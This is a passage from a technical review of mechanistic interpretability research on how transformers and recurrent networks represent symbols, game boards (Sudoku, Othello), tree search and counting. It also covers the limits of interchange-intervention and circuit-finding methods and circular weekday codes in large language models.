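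Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, built a network by hand. They wrote symbolic programs as lists of rules such as "if these symbols are present, write those", and translated the programs automatically into the weights of a modified transformer. One of their target tasks is to continue patterns in the prompt. If the prompt shows that "twice x" becomes "x x", the network should turn "twice a" into "a a". It should do the same when a nonsense word replaces "twice", so that it can't rely on what the word means.

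Smolensky and colleagues proved that their programming language can express any computation. Their work shows that a type of transformer can process symbols exactly, and every weight in it has a known purpose. It doesn't show that training produces the same mechanism, and they present their results as a source of hypotheses about trained networks.

Many experiments have found that a code made of separate fillers and roles does not guarantee that a network can handle new combinations of them. In one that McCoy and colleagues describe, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object.

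Their own test with missing pairs doesn't contradict this, because they left the pairs out only when fitting the formula, and the networks had seen them all in training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop a systematic code only for combinations it has encountered. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that gives each word a vector from a lookup table. In word2vec, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". But if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place. The pattern comes from training on each word, and the table has no rule for extending it to new words. Whether this also explains the failures of more complex networks is an open question.

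### Four methods from one formula

If networks store pairs this way, researchers should find the same structure with other tools. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue that this structure explains why four common methods of interpreting networks work.

They fitted the formula to recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers, where it preserved the correct output 99.97% of the time. They also fitted it to six large models given sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". It explained over 90% of the variance in three models built to produce sentence vectors. For the other three, which were ordinary language models, they report only that it explained over 60%. They then used the fitted formula to construct each of the four methods.

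**Analogies.** If two lists differ only in their second item, subtracting one vector from the other cancels all the other terms. The difference between the vectors for 3 5 0 and 3 1 0 is therefore the same as the difference between the vectors for 2 5 7 and 2 1 7. Analogies built from the formula were at least as accurate as those built from the networks' own vectors.

A probe for the second item can undo the transformation W, unbind the second role and compare the result with each filler. All three steps are linear, so together they form a linear probe. Probes built this way largely matched trained ones.

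Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The formula gives a dictionary with one feature for each pair, such as "actor as subject". These features explained 96% of the variance on average, slightly less than the features of trained autoencoders did.

Activation patching copies a vector from one run of a model into another. If the two prompts differ only in their subject, the formula predicts that the two vectors differ by the old subject's pair minus the new one's. Zhang and McCoy added this predicted difference instead of copying the vector. Across layers and positions, the effects of the two procedures correlated above 0.999 in all three language models.

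In some recurrent networks, the constructed and trained probes performed poorly at the same positions, even though the decoder still produced the right output from the formula's vectors. A vector can therefore contain information that a linear probe can't fully recover, and this may also be true in the variable-lookup network.

The four methods don't support the formula equally. Analogies, patching and a dictionary of pairs would work just as well if every pair had its own unrelated vector, because they only require the pairs to add up. The probes are more specific evidence, since they use the same filler vectors for every position. But even a fit with shared filler vectors can reproduce unrelated pair vectors if it has enough dimensions. In the patching experiments, Zhang and McCoy used 128 dimensions for 82 words and four for three roles, which is enough. The formula did generalise to missing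 pairs in a small test they ran. However, their sentences all had the same form and they specified the roles by hand, so we don't yet know whether one formula can explain these methods' results on ordinary text.

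## Sudoku and Othello: distributed board states and single-purpose neurons

A transformer could store a Sudoku grid like a list, with the digits as fillers and the cells as roles. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) looked for a cell-by-cell code in a transformer that solves Sudoku, but instead found a code organised by rows, columns and boxes. They also found single neurons that each do one job for one cell, whereas in modular addition no neuron stands for a number.

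A Sudoku grid has 81 cells and 27 units (the rows, columns and 3 × 3 boxes), and each digit from 1 to 9 must appear once in every unit. The network had eight layers, a residual stream of 576 numbers and 3,456 neurons in each MLP layer. It was trained on 2.7 million puzzles, each written as a sequence of placements such as "5 in row 1, column 1". The clues came first, followed by the steps of a solving program.

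The program first fills every cell that has only one possible digit left (a naked single). It then looks for a digit that fits in only one cell of a unit (a hidden single). If it finds neither, it guesses and backtracks when the guess fails. The trained network completely solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

### One deduction on a small grid

This smaller puzzle uses the digits 1 to 4 and has 2 × 2 boxes.

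| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | ? | | 1 |
| Row 2 | 4 | | | |
| Row 3 | | | 3 | |
| Row 4 | | 3 | | |

The cell with the question mark is a naked single. Row 1 contains a 1, column 2 contains a 3 and the top-left box contains a 4, so only 2 remains. The deduction uses only facts of the form "this digit is already in this unit", so it doesn't matter which cell of column 2 holds the 3. A full-sized puzzle has 27 × 9 = 243 such facts.

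### A board stored by rows, columns and boxes

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes on the network's vector at the token that marks the end of the clues.

| What the probes predicted | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in a cell | 81 | about 80% |
| Whether a digit is still possible in a cell | 729 | 100% |
| Whether a digit is already in a unit | 243 | 100% |

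The two perfect scores don't show which code the network uses, because each set of facts determines the other. A digit is possible in an empty cell if none of the cell's three units contains it. In a solvable puzzle, a digit is missing from a row exactly when at least one cell in the row can still take it. A linear probe can check either condition by counting.

The directions of the probes are better evidence for a code by units. Suppose the network has a separate direction for "there is a 3 in this unit" for each of the 27 units, all equally long and at right angles. The probe for "a 3 is possible in this cell" would combine the directions for the cell's row, column and box. Two cells that share only a row would have one of these three directions in common, so their probes would have a cosine similarity of 1/3. For cells that share a row and a box, it would be 2/3. The measured averages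 in layer 6 were about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to zero for cells that share no unit. The code by units is also more compact, since its 243 directions fit into 576 dimensions without interference, while the 729 needed for every combination of cell and digit do not.

But these facts can't be the whole board state. Suppose a cell already contains a 5, and its units contain every digit except 9. A network that tracked only the digits in each unit could still place a 9 there. The network must therefore also record which cells are filled, and Kniazev and Fijalkow don't identify that part of the code.

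To test whether the network uses the unit directions, they edited 300 boards so that the digit the network was about to place already appeared to be in the cell's row, column and box. In layer 4, this lowered that placement's average logit from 16.8 to −7.9, and the network almost always chose a different placement. The new choice was legal on the original board in 73% of cases, so the edit hadn't simply disrupted the network.

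Probes from layers 1 to 3 fail on later layers, which Kniazev and Fijalkow take to mean that the code appears only at layer 4. Yet the edit also worked at the earliest point they tested, where it lowered the logit by 14 and changed the network's choice 98.7% of the time. They took the new values from the puzzle step just after the placement, so the edit may also have carried the simpler information that this placement had already happened.

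Attention heads in the middle layers help apply the rules. Many focus on one unit or a group of neighbouring units, where they lower the logits of digits already present and raise those of missing digits. When the researchers ablated three such heads, the logits of illegal placements in each head's region rose by 0.9 to 1.7, while those in a comparison region fell slightly.

### Ninety-one neurons for 81 cells

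In the last MLP layer, Kniazev and Fijalkow looked for neurons that respond when a particular cell has exactly one possible digit. They found 91, which cover all 81 cells. Ten cells have two neurons and the rest have one.

Each of these neurons raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount and hardly affects other cells, so it determines which cell the network fills next, not which digit goes there. In 98.77% of naked singles, the right digit already had the highest logit of the nine before the last MLP layer.

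To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose that in the small grid "2 in row 1, column 2" has a logit of 6, and the other digits in that cell have logits of 1. In the cell to its left, 2 and 3 are both possible and both have a logit of 6. The neuron for row 1, column 2 adds 11 to the logit of every digit in that cell, giving 17 for the 2 and 12 for the others. The 2 now leads both placements on the left by 11 and still leads the other digits in its own cell by 5. After the softmax, it is about 150 times as probable as any other digit in that cell.

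The researchers tested this on 1,000 boards with two naked singles at once. They replaced the activation of the neuron or neurons for the cell the network was about to fill with its average value. The right placement's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the other naked single's logit rose by 0.66. A separate calculation from the neurons' output weights gives a boost of only 3.0, but that figure probably has to be multiplied by the activation, which is well above 1 when a neuron fires.

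The mechanism is symbolic with respect to digits, because it treats all nine alike, but not with respect to cells. A person needs only one rule to find naked singles in any cell, whereas the network has a separate detector for each cell and could in principle learn some detectors and not others.

The detectors reflect the solving program as well as the rules of Sudoku. A hidden single would be an equally correct next step, but the program always fills naked singles first, so the network has to recognise naked singles to imitate it. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied one network and didn't trace how it finds hidden singles or makes guesses.

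### Othello and the tangled code

Their method comes from research on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far. Its training included neither a board nor the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games that opened with that move.

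Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time in every layer, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. When the researchers used these nonlinear probes to edit a disc in the network's activations, the predicted moves mostly matched the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. They concluded that the board code appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

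A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for these variables reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white reached at most 75%.

The reason is a multiplication. Let s be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The network stores

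m = s × t,

which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". To recover the colour, a probe has to calculate m × t, and no weighted sum of m and t gives this product. A hidden layer can compute it. Empty squares cause no difficulty, and about half the squares are empty on average over a game. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colours of the rest would therefore be right about 75% of the time, which matches the linear probes' score.

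Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner by adding a single vector in each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors. Further evidence comes from attention heads that attend only to every second move, and so to one player's moves.

"Tangled" therefore described the relation between the code and the variables that researchers had chosen. The Sudoku network is similar, since probes for the digit in each cell decode its board poorly, while probes for units decode it perfectly. Nanda and colleagues give an example from physics. If a neuron in a model of gravity represented the square of a distance, it would be a nonlinear code for distance but a linear code for the quantity in Newton's law.

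Researchers could make any code linear if they were free to define a variable as whatever the probe detects. "Mine" and "yours" avoid this problem because they come from the rules of Othello, independently of the network. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, not on their colour.

The linear code appears in more than one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes work even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

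### Local rules that build and use the board

Othello-GPT seems to build the board from many local rules rather than by updating it after each move. Updating would take up to 60 steps in sequence, and the model has only eight layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which earlier researchers found in a single neuron. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the code for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

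This rule is a heuristic because it doesn't check whose discs are on B4 and C4. If B4 belonged to the opponent and C4 to the player, the move wouldn't trap anything in that direction, and C4 should stay "mine". Other neurons must then correct the error.

The neurons that use the finished board can be more exact. A move at C1 is legal if C1 is empty, D2 holds an opponent's disc and E3 holds one of the player's own. A neuron that checks this pattern is right whenever it fires. A complete set of such neurons, covering every line from every square, would implement the legal-move rule case by case. A network that uses a long list of local checks may therefore still have the general rule.

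Singh and colleagues looked for rule-like neurons by fitting a decision tree (a short series of yes/no questions about the board) to each neuron. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Predictions stayed accurate when the researchers replaced such neurons with the corresponding trees, but became much worse when they removed the neurons.

They also ablated the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific but usually incomplete, and the network's moves remained legal 99.8% of the time. Othello-GPT must have other ways to recognise the same moves, whereas the Sudoku network depends heavily on one or two neurons for each cell.

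In both networks, the earlier layers represent the board state as directions spread over many neurons, where small errors and corrections can add up. Many neurons in later layers respond strongly to one configuration of that state and little to anything else, so they work almost like yes/no switches even though their activations are continuous. These neurons take the distributed state as their input, so the two parts are stages of one algorithm.

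Othello-GPT may also contain circuits that run in parallel. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler circuit might be enough to predict them. Editing the model's board representation still changed its predictions at that stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The model could be using two circuits, or one that refines its predictions from layer to layer.

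### One board for two sets of rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested how a single network handles conflicting rules by training it on two versions of Othello. In one, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour, so the same moves can lead to different boards under the two versions.

The network used much the same board code for both games. The probe directions for the standard game and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers, and directions learned from one game were nearly as good for editing the other game's board. With a more distant version, in which trapped discs disappear, the similarity was about 0.67. Rotating one set of directions to match the other raised it above 0.90, but the same procedure raises the similarity of random directions to 0.68. The edits are better evidence of a shared code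 here, because directions learned from one game still worked nearly as well on the other.

When the moves so far fit both games, the best prediction is an average of the two games' predictions, weighted by how likely each game is. If the games are equally likely and the first allows ten legal moves, a move that is legal only in the first should get a probability of ½ × 1/10, or 5%. Chawla and colleagues found a circuit in the middle layers that represents which game is being played, and changing it altered which rules the network applied. The network uses different procedures for different inputs, but these procedures share a board state and differ mainly where the rules conflict.

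### Backward search in a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a tree-search network whose main units are attention heads that work for any item. The network receives the connections of a 16-node tree in random order, then a goal and the root, and must output the path from root to goal. With six layers and one head per layer, it solved 99.7% of new trees.

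Suppose the path is 1 → 2 → 5 → 9, and node 1 also leads to 3. To choose between 2 and 3, the network works backwards from the goal. The first layer attaches each node's parent to it and copies the goal, 9, to the final position. The second layer finds the connection that ends at 9 and copies 9's parent, 5. The third layer does the same for 5 and finds 2, which is the next step. A network with six layers can trace back at most five connections this way.

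To test this, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output from another tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. For paths of up to five connections, performance hardly changed, as it should if the head passes on only that node.

For longer paths, the network also searches backwards from other nodes. It stores the partial paths at positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. If the final position holds B → C → G and another holds A → E → B, the network can join them at B. Replacing the vectors at these storage positions had no effect on paths of up to four connections, little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that. The partial searches run in parallel on the same input and matter when the main search is too short.

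The last two layers add a heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. If the goal is more than one step away, the next node can't be a dead end. This settles the choice when only one child has children, but not when both do.

The same heads can climb from 9 to 5 or from any other node to its parent, so this mechanism is closer to a symbolic rule than the Sudoku detectors are. The number of layers still limits how far it can climb. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that write out each step, first from goal to root and then in reverse. These transformers can handle longer paths by writing more steps instead of using more layers.

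### When a neuron can have a single job

The Sudoku and Othello networks have enough neurons to dedicate some to a single purpose. The Sudoku network has 3,456 neurons in its last MLP layer for a board of 81 cells, and the Othello network has 2,048 neurons per layer for 60 playable squares. The rules also define exactly when each single-purpose neuron should fire, so researchers can check it against every board in a test set.

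Sudoku and legal moves in Othello are finite, exact tasks that break down into separate yes/no conditions, each tied to a few output tokens. For example, a naked single in Sudoku concerns one cell and its nine possible placements. Modular addition is also finite and exact, but its networks spread every answer over many neurons, so those two properties aren't enough to produce single-purpose neurons. Every pair of numbers in modular addition has the same kind of answer, and the network can use the same waves to compute all of them.

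Language has far more concepts than a model has neurons, and few of those concepts have exact boundaries. Neurons in large language models often mix unrelated concepts, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. A search for one neuron per condition is therefore much less likely to succeed in a large language model than in a toy model. A large model could still combine a distributed state with sharp detectors, but the detectors might be directions or groups of neurons. Even in Othello-GPT, the short decision trees did not give a good description of more than half of the neurons in layer 5.

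## Counting networks: what an intervention can prove

Researchers can check a single-purpose Sudoku neuron directly, but they first have to find a variable that is spread over many neurons. They can search for a part of the network's state that, when changed, alters the output as a program predicts. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) used this method in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* to look for a number in networks that count. Other researchers have since asked how much a successful search proves.

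### Three programs for one task

The network reads a row of D tokens and then a trigger, T. It must write as many R tokens as there were D tokens, then stop. For example, D D D T should lead to R R R. The rows contain 1 to 20 D tokens, and Grant and colleagues left rows of 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training. No token stands for a number, and the network only learns to predict the next token. The main version of the task has three kinds of D token. In another, D and R are the same token, so only the trigger separates the two halves.

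The researchers trained small transformers and two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. They compared the networks with three programs:

- Up-Down keeps one number, Count, which goes up with each D and down with each R. A second variable, Phase, records whether the trigger has appeared. The program stops when Count returns to zero.
- Up-Up counts the D tokens and the R tokens separately and stops when the two numbers are equal.
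- The recomputing program stores no total. At every step, it gives each D a value of +1 and each R a value of −1 and adds them all up again.

All three programs solve the task perfectly, so the network's accuracy can't distinguish them.

### One swap

An interchange intervention can distinguish the programs. The researchers run the network on two inputs, a source and a target, copy part of the network's internal state from the source run into the target run, and let the target run continue. Each program predicts what should happen next.

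Suppose the source is D D D D D and the target is D D T R. Without a swap, the network should write one more R in the target run and stop.

| Value copied from the source | Program | Further R tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Count (5 replaces 1) | Up-Down | 5 |
| Number of D tokens (5 replaces 2) | Up-Up | 4 |
| Number of R tokens (0 replaces 1) | Up-Up | 2 |
| Value of the latest token (+1 replaces −1) | Recomputing | 3 |

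Replacing Count is difficult because the network has no labelled slot for it. Suppose the network's state consists of two neurons, with Count stored along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and Phase along (−0.8, 0.6). Phase is −1 before the trigger and +1 after it. The source state is (3.8, 3.4), with a Count of 5 and a Phase of −1, and the target state is (−0.2, 1.4), with a Count of 1 and a Phase of +1. Replacing only the target's Count with the source's gives (2.2, 4.6), which has a Count of 5 and still has a Phase of +1. Copying the first neuron instead gives (3.8, 1.4), which has a Count of 3.4 instead of 5 and reverses the sign of Phase, changing it from +1 to −2.2.

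Grant and colleagues saw a similar failure in an LSTM with 20 neurons. The activity of two neurons closely followed Count, but swapping both produced the predicted output only 39.9% of the time.

Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns which directions to swap. It rotates the state with a matrix Q, exchanges some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

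new state = Q⁻¹((I − S)Q × target state + SQ × source state)

Here I is the identity matrix, and S keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only Q, so that the output after a swap matches the program's prediction. Grant and colleagues used 10,000 swaps to fit Q and 1,000 others to test it. A swap counted as a success only if the network was correct on every token that the program determined. The share of swaps that succeeded is called the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

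### Where a running counter fits

The table gives the swap accuracy for the recurrent networks.

| Network | D and R tokens | Count | Phase | Number of D tokens | Number of R tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | different | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LSTM | different | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GRU | same | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| LSTM | same | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

When D and R are different tokens, Up-Down fits both kinds of network far better than Up-Up does. The networks seem to store a running count that they can raise and lower, although the training data contains no number labels.

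This solution also seems to develop as a unit. In the GRUs, swap accuracy for Count rose at about the same time as task accuracy and then levelled off with it. If the networks had first learned a separate solution for each number and merged them later, swap accuracy should have lagged behind task accuracy.

Neither program fits the GRUs that use the same token for D and R. In one such GRU, the state moved along a line during the first half of the task. At the trigger it jumped to the start of a parallel line, then moved in the same direction at a speed that depended on the number. Grant and colleagues wrote a fourth program that works this way, but its swap accuracy was only 58.1%.

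They then replaced the rotation, which keeps the directions for different variables at right angles, with a linear map that lets them overlap. In the same GRUs, swap accuracy rose to 0.99 for Count and Phase, but also to 0.97 and 0.98 for Up-Up's two counters. Count is the number of D tokens minus the number of R tokens, so a map that can mix variables can probably convert one program's variables into the other's. Grant and colleagues conclude that the map makes Count recoverable and controllable, but they do not conclude that these GRUs have a separate Count variable. The map does not fit every program equally well. The fourth program reached 89.4% in these GRUs and 72.2% in those with different tokens.

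### Errors that depend on the number

Swaps of Count in the GRUs failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart, and accuracy declined fairly smoothly. In a computer program, replacing 3 with 17 is no harder than replacing it with 4. Grant and colleagues therefore call the GRUs' variables "graded" or "symbol-like". People show related effects of size and distance in many tasks with numbers.

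The smooth decline may partly come from the search. Small counts were more common in the networks' training, because a network passes through them on the way to larger ones, and also among the swaps used to fit Q. A rotation fitted mostly to small counts could misplace large ones even if the network stored every number equally precisely. Grant and colleagues mention both imbalances but don't separate their effects. Fitting Q again with every count equally common could separate them.

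### A transformer that starts again at each step

Swap accuracy for Count was only 0.11 to 0.13 in the transformers. To check for any running total, the researchers replaced the entire vector at one R token after the first layer with a vector from another sequence. A network that relied on this vector for its total would have continued from the other sequence's count. Instead, the transformers finished the original sequence correctly 96.4% of the time.

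The architecture explains why. To update a total one token at a time, each position has to read the previous position's total from the layer below, so every further token requires another layer. These transformers had only two layers, but they could attend to all the tokens so far and recompute the balance.

Grant and colleagues show how a single attention head could do this in a one-layer transformer that has no information about position. Suppose the head attends equally to all D and R tokens, with a value of +1 for each D and −1 for each R. After three D tokens and two R tokens, the average is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. After the third R it is 0, and the network stops. The head doesn't need the count itself because it only has to detect when the average reaches zero. When the researchers added the contribution of an extra token to the attention sum, the stopping point moved as predicted every time.

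Transformers that received position information partly relied on it, since the number can be inferred from the trigger's position. Swaps of the latest token's value reached 0.80 in these networks and 0.94 in networks trained with filler tokens scattered through the first half, which made position less useful.

### A fit to networks that can't do the task

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can take any reversible form, then under a few assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some map makes the two fit with perfect swap accuracy. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states and that, for every possible output, each layer has a state that leads to it. Roughly, the state then identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can itself compute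 what the algorithm would answer after a swap and choose a state that makes the network give that answer.

Their experiments used reversible neural networks as maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs either both contain equal items or both contain unequal items. In a network with random, untrained weights, the most complex map gave a swap accuracy of more than 80% for an algorithm that first checks each pair for equality.

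The other task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, yet the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. It fitted the smaller models less well after training than before. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training.

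High swap accuracy with such a map therefore doesn't show that the network runs the algorithm, or even that it can do the task. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the map. An algorithm that copies the first item stayed at about 50% in the matching task, even with the flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were still too small.

A linear map was more informative, because its accuracy in the largest Pythia model rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect. Another direction in the model determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

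In an example with invented numbers, the extra neuron is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the value along the verb direction is −0.5, where negative values give "is". The sentence "The man next to the counter" has the state (−1, −0.5), and the same sentence about a woman has (1, −0.5). The map treats the diagonal direction (1, 1) as a single variable. Replacing the man's value along this diagonal with the woman's changes his state to (0, 0.5), and the verb changes to "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, but the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

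The researchers call this a parasite feature. It links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They also report such features in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. This makes the linear results for the counting GRUs harder to interpret, although a parasite feature isn't needed to explain why both programs fitted.

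### Many explanations of one small network

Even without a flexible map, too many explanations can succeed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit.

Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true. These algorithms have different intermediate results, so they are competing accounts of how a network gets its answer.

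The researchers removed everything outside a candidate circuit and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did. On average, each circuit's neurons were consistent with 535.8 sets of logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also started from algorithms and looked for neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They tested only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

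Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

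Some of this abundance comes from counting two circuits as different even if they differ by only a single connection that does nothing useful. But that can't explain why two different algorithms both passed every intervention. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a similar problem in pretrained language models, where several groups of neurons could each be sufficient for the same answer. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence was low and less common when it was high.

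### Narrowing the choice

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. A ban on nonlinear maps would miss real codes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical defence of the method, describes small recurrent networks that repeat lists using "onion" codes, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its order of magnitude gives the position. It also reports that there is no known example of a nonlinear variable in a pretrained large language model, so the ban may matter less for those models.

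Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simple explanations or small circuits did not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an alternative explanation. They also discuss a pragmatic position, on which several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict or control the network. That may be enough for someone who wants to change the network's answer, but it doesn't establish whether the network contains one algorithm or two.

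Testing on new inputs provides stronger evidence. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on names that weren't used to fit them, swap accuracy was low. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names, which the proposed algorithm doesn't use. An equivalent test for the counting networks would fit Q without any swaps involving, say, 8 or 13, then test it on swaps that involve those numbers.

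Researchers can also check whether a swap leaves the network in a state it normally reaches. In the example with the man and the woman, the extra neuron ended up at 0, a value it never takes in a real sentence. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proposes a training penalty that keeps swapped states close to natural ones. For a swap that sets Count to 5 after the trigger, the penalty would keep the swapped state close to the average state in real sequences with five R tokens still to write.

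An explanation can also predict mistakes. If a counting network has read five D tokens but its Count is 6, Up-Down predicts that the network will write six R tokens even without a swap. Networks that are right more than 99% of the time offer few chances to test this, but narrower networks or longer rows should produce more errors. There is evidence of this kind for Quirke and Barez's five-digit addition network, whose circuit accounts for its errors on long carries.

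### Which claims of coexistence are weaker

These results weaken claims that are supported mainly by a successful search. For the GRUs that use one token for both D and R, linear maps can extract the variables of either Up-Down or Up-Up, but this doesn't show that the network runs both programs. It may have a single code from which both sets of variables can be calculated. There is stronger evidence that the matrix and coset accounts of permutation networks describe the same process, because a proof connects them and the trained weights have the properties that both accounts require.

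Finding several sufficient circuits is also weak evidence that they run in parallel. The 85 circuits in the XOR network share six hidden neurons, so they must overlap heavily. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a more specific test. If either of two circuits is enough to produce the answer, damaging one has little effect, but restoring one in a damaged network brings the answer back. If both are needed, damaging either one destroys the answer, and restoring just one doesn't help. The test still assumes that the intervention doesn't activate a normally inactive circuit. *Position* (2026) recommends that researchers state this assumption, among others, openly.

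The evidence for parallel frequencies in modular addition is largely unaffected, because Nanda and colleagues used ordinary sine and cosine waves, which they hadn't fitted to make an intervention succeed. The evidence for memorised answers alongside a general rule also holds, because the two behave differently on unseen pairs and change at different times in training.

The edits to board states in Othello and to item and position pairs in lists fall in between. For both, researchers fitted the directions to the networks' activations, but not to the outcome of the edits. A parasite feature is therefore less likely than in distributed alignment search, which trains the map until the swaps work. The tests on missing pairs further support the list codes.

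## Addition and counting in large language models

A large language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, using the same weights as for everything else. Researchers have found circles, waves and single-purpose neurons in such models that look much like those in toy transformers, but similar structures may serve different functions. Most of the models they analysed date from 2021 to 2024, and the newer ones are fairly small open models, so none is a current frontier model.

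### Circles for weekdays and months

Questions about weekdays and months can require modular addition. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent the weekdays as points on a circle in calendar order, and the months on another circle, and argued that the models use these circles to calculate the answers. GPT-2 also has both circles, but its accuracy on both tasks was trivial, so having the circles isn't enough to do the addition.

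A circle of weekdays suggests that the points between two days also mean something, such as late Monday or "Monday or Tuesday". Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven days and moved the model's weekday vector along it at constant speed. When they did this in an early layer, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between.

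The model stores the time of day mostly outside the plane of the weekday circle. Adding a clock time to the prompt moved the weekday vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. The researchers also asked the model to predict the hour of a train. Moving the weekday vector halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that left the day uncertain mostly moved the vector towards the centre of the circle rather than around it.

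The weekdays therefore behave like seven discrete states arranged in a circle. Part of the step-like pattern comes from the logits for the weekday names, although a weaker pattern remained when the researchers excluded them. Weekdays are also inherently discrete, so the result may not extend to colours or other continuous quantities.

### Numbers on a helix

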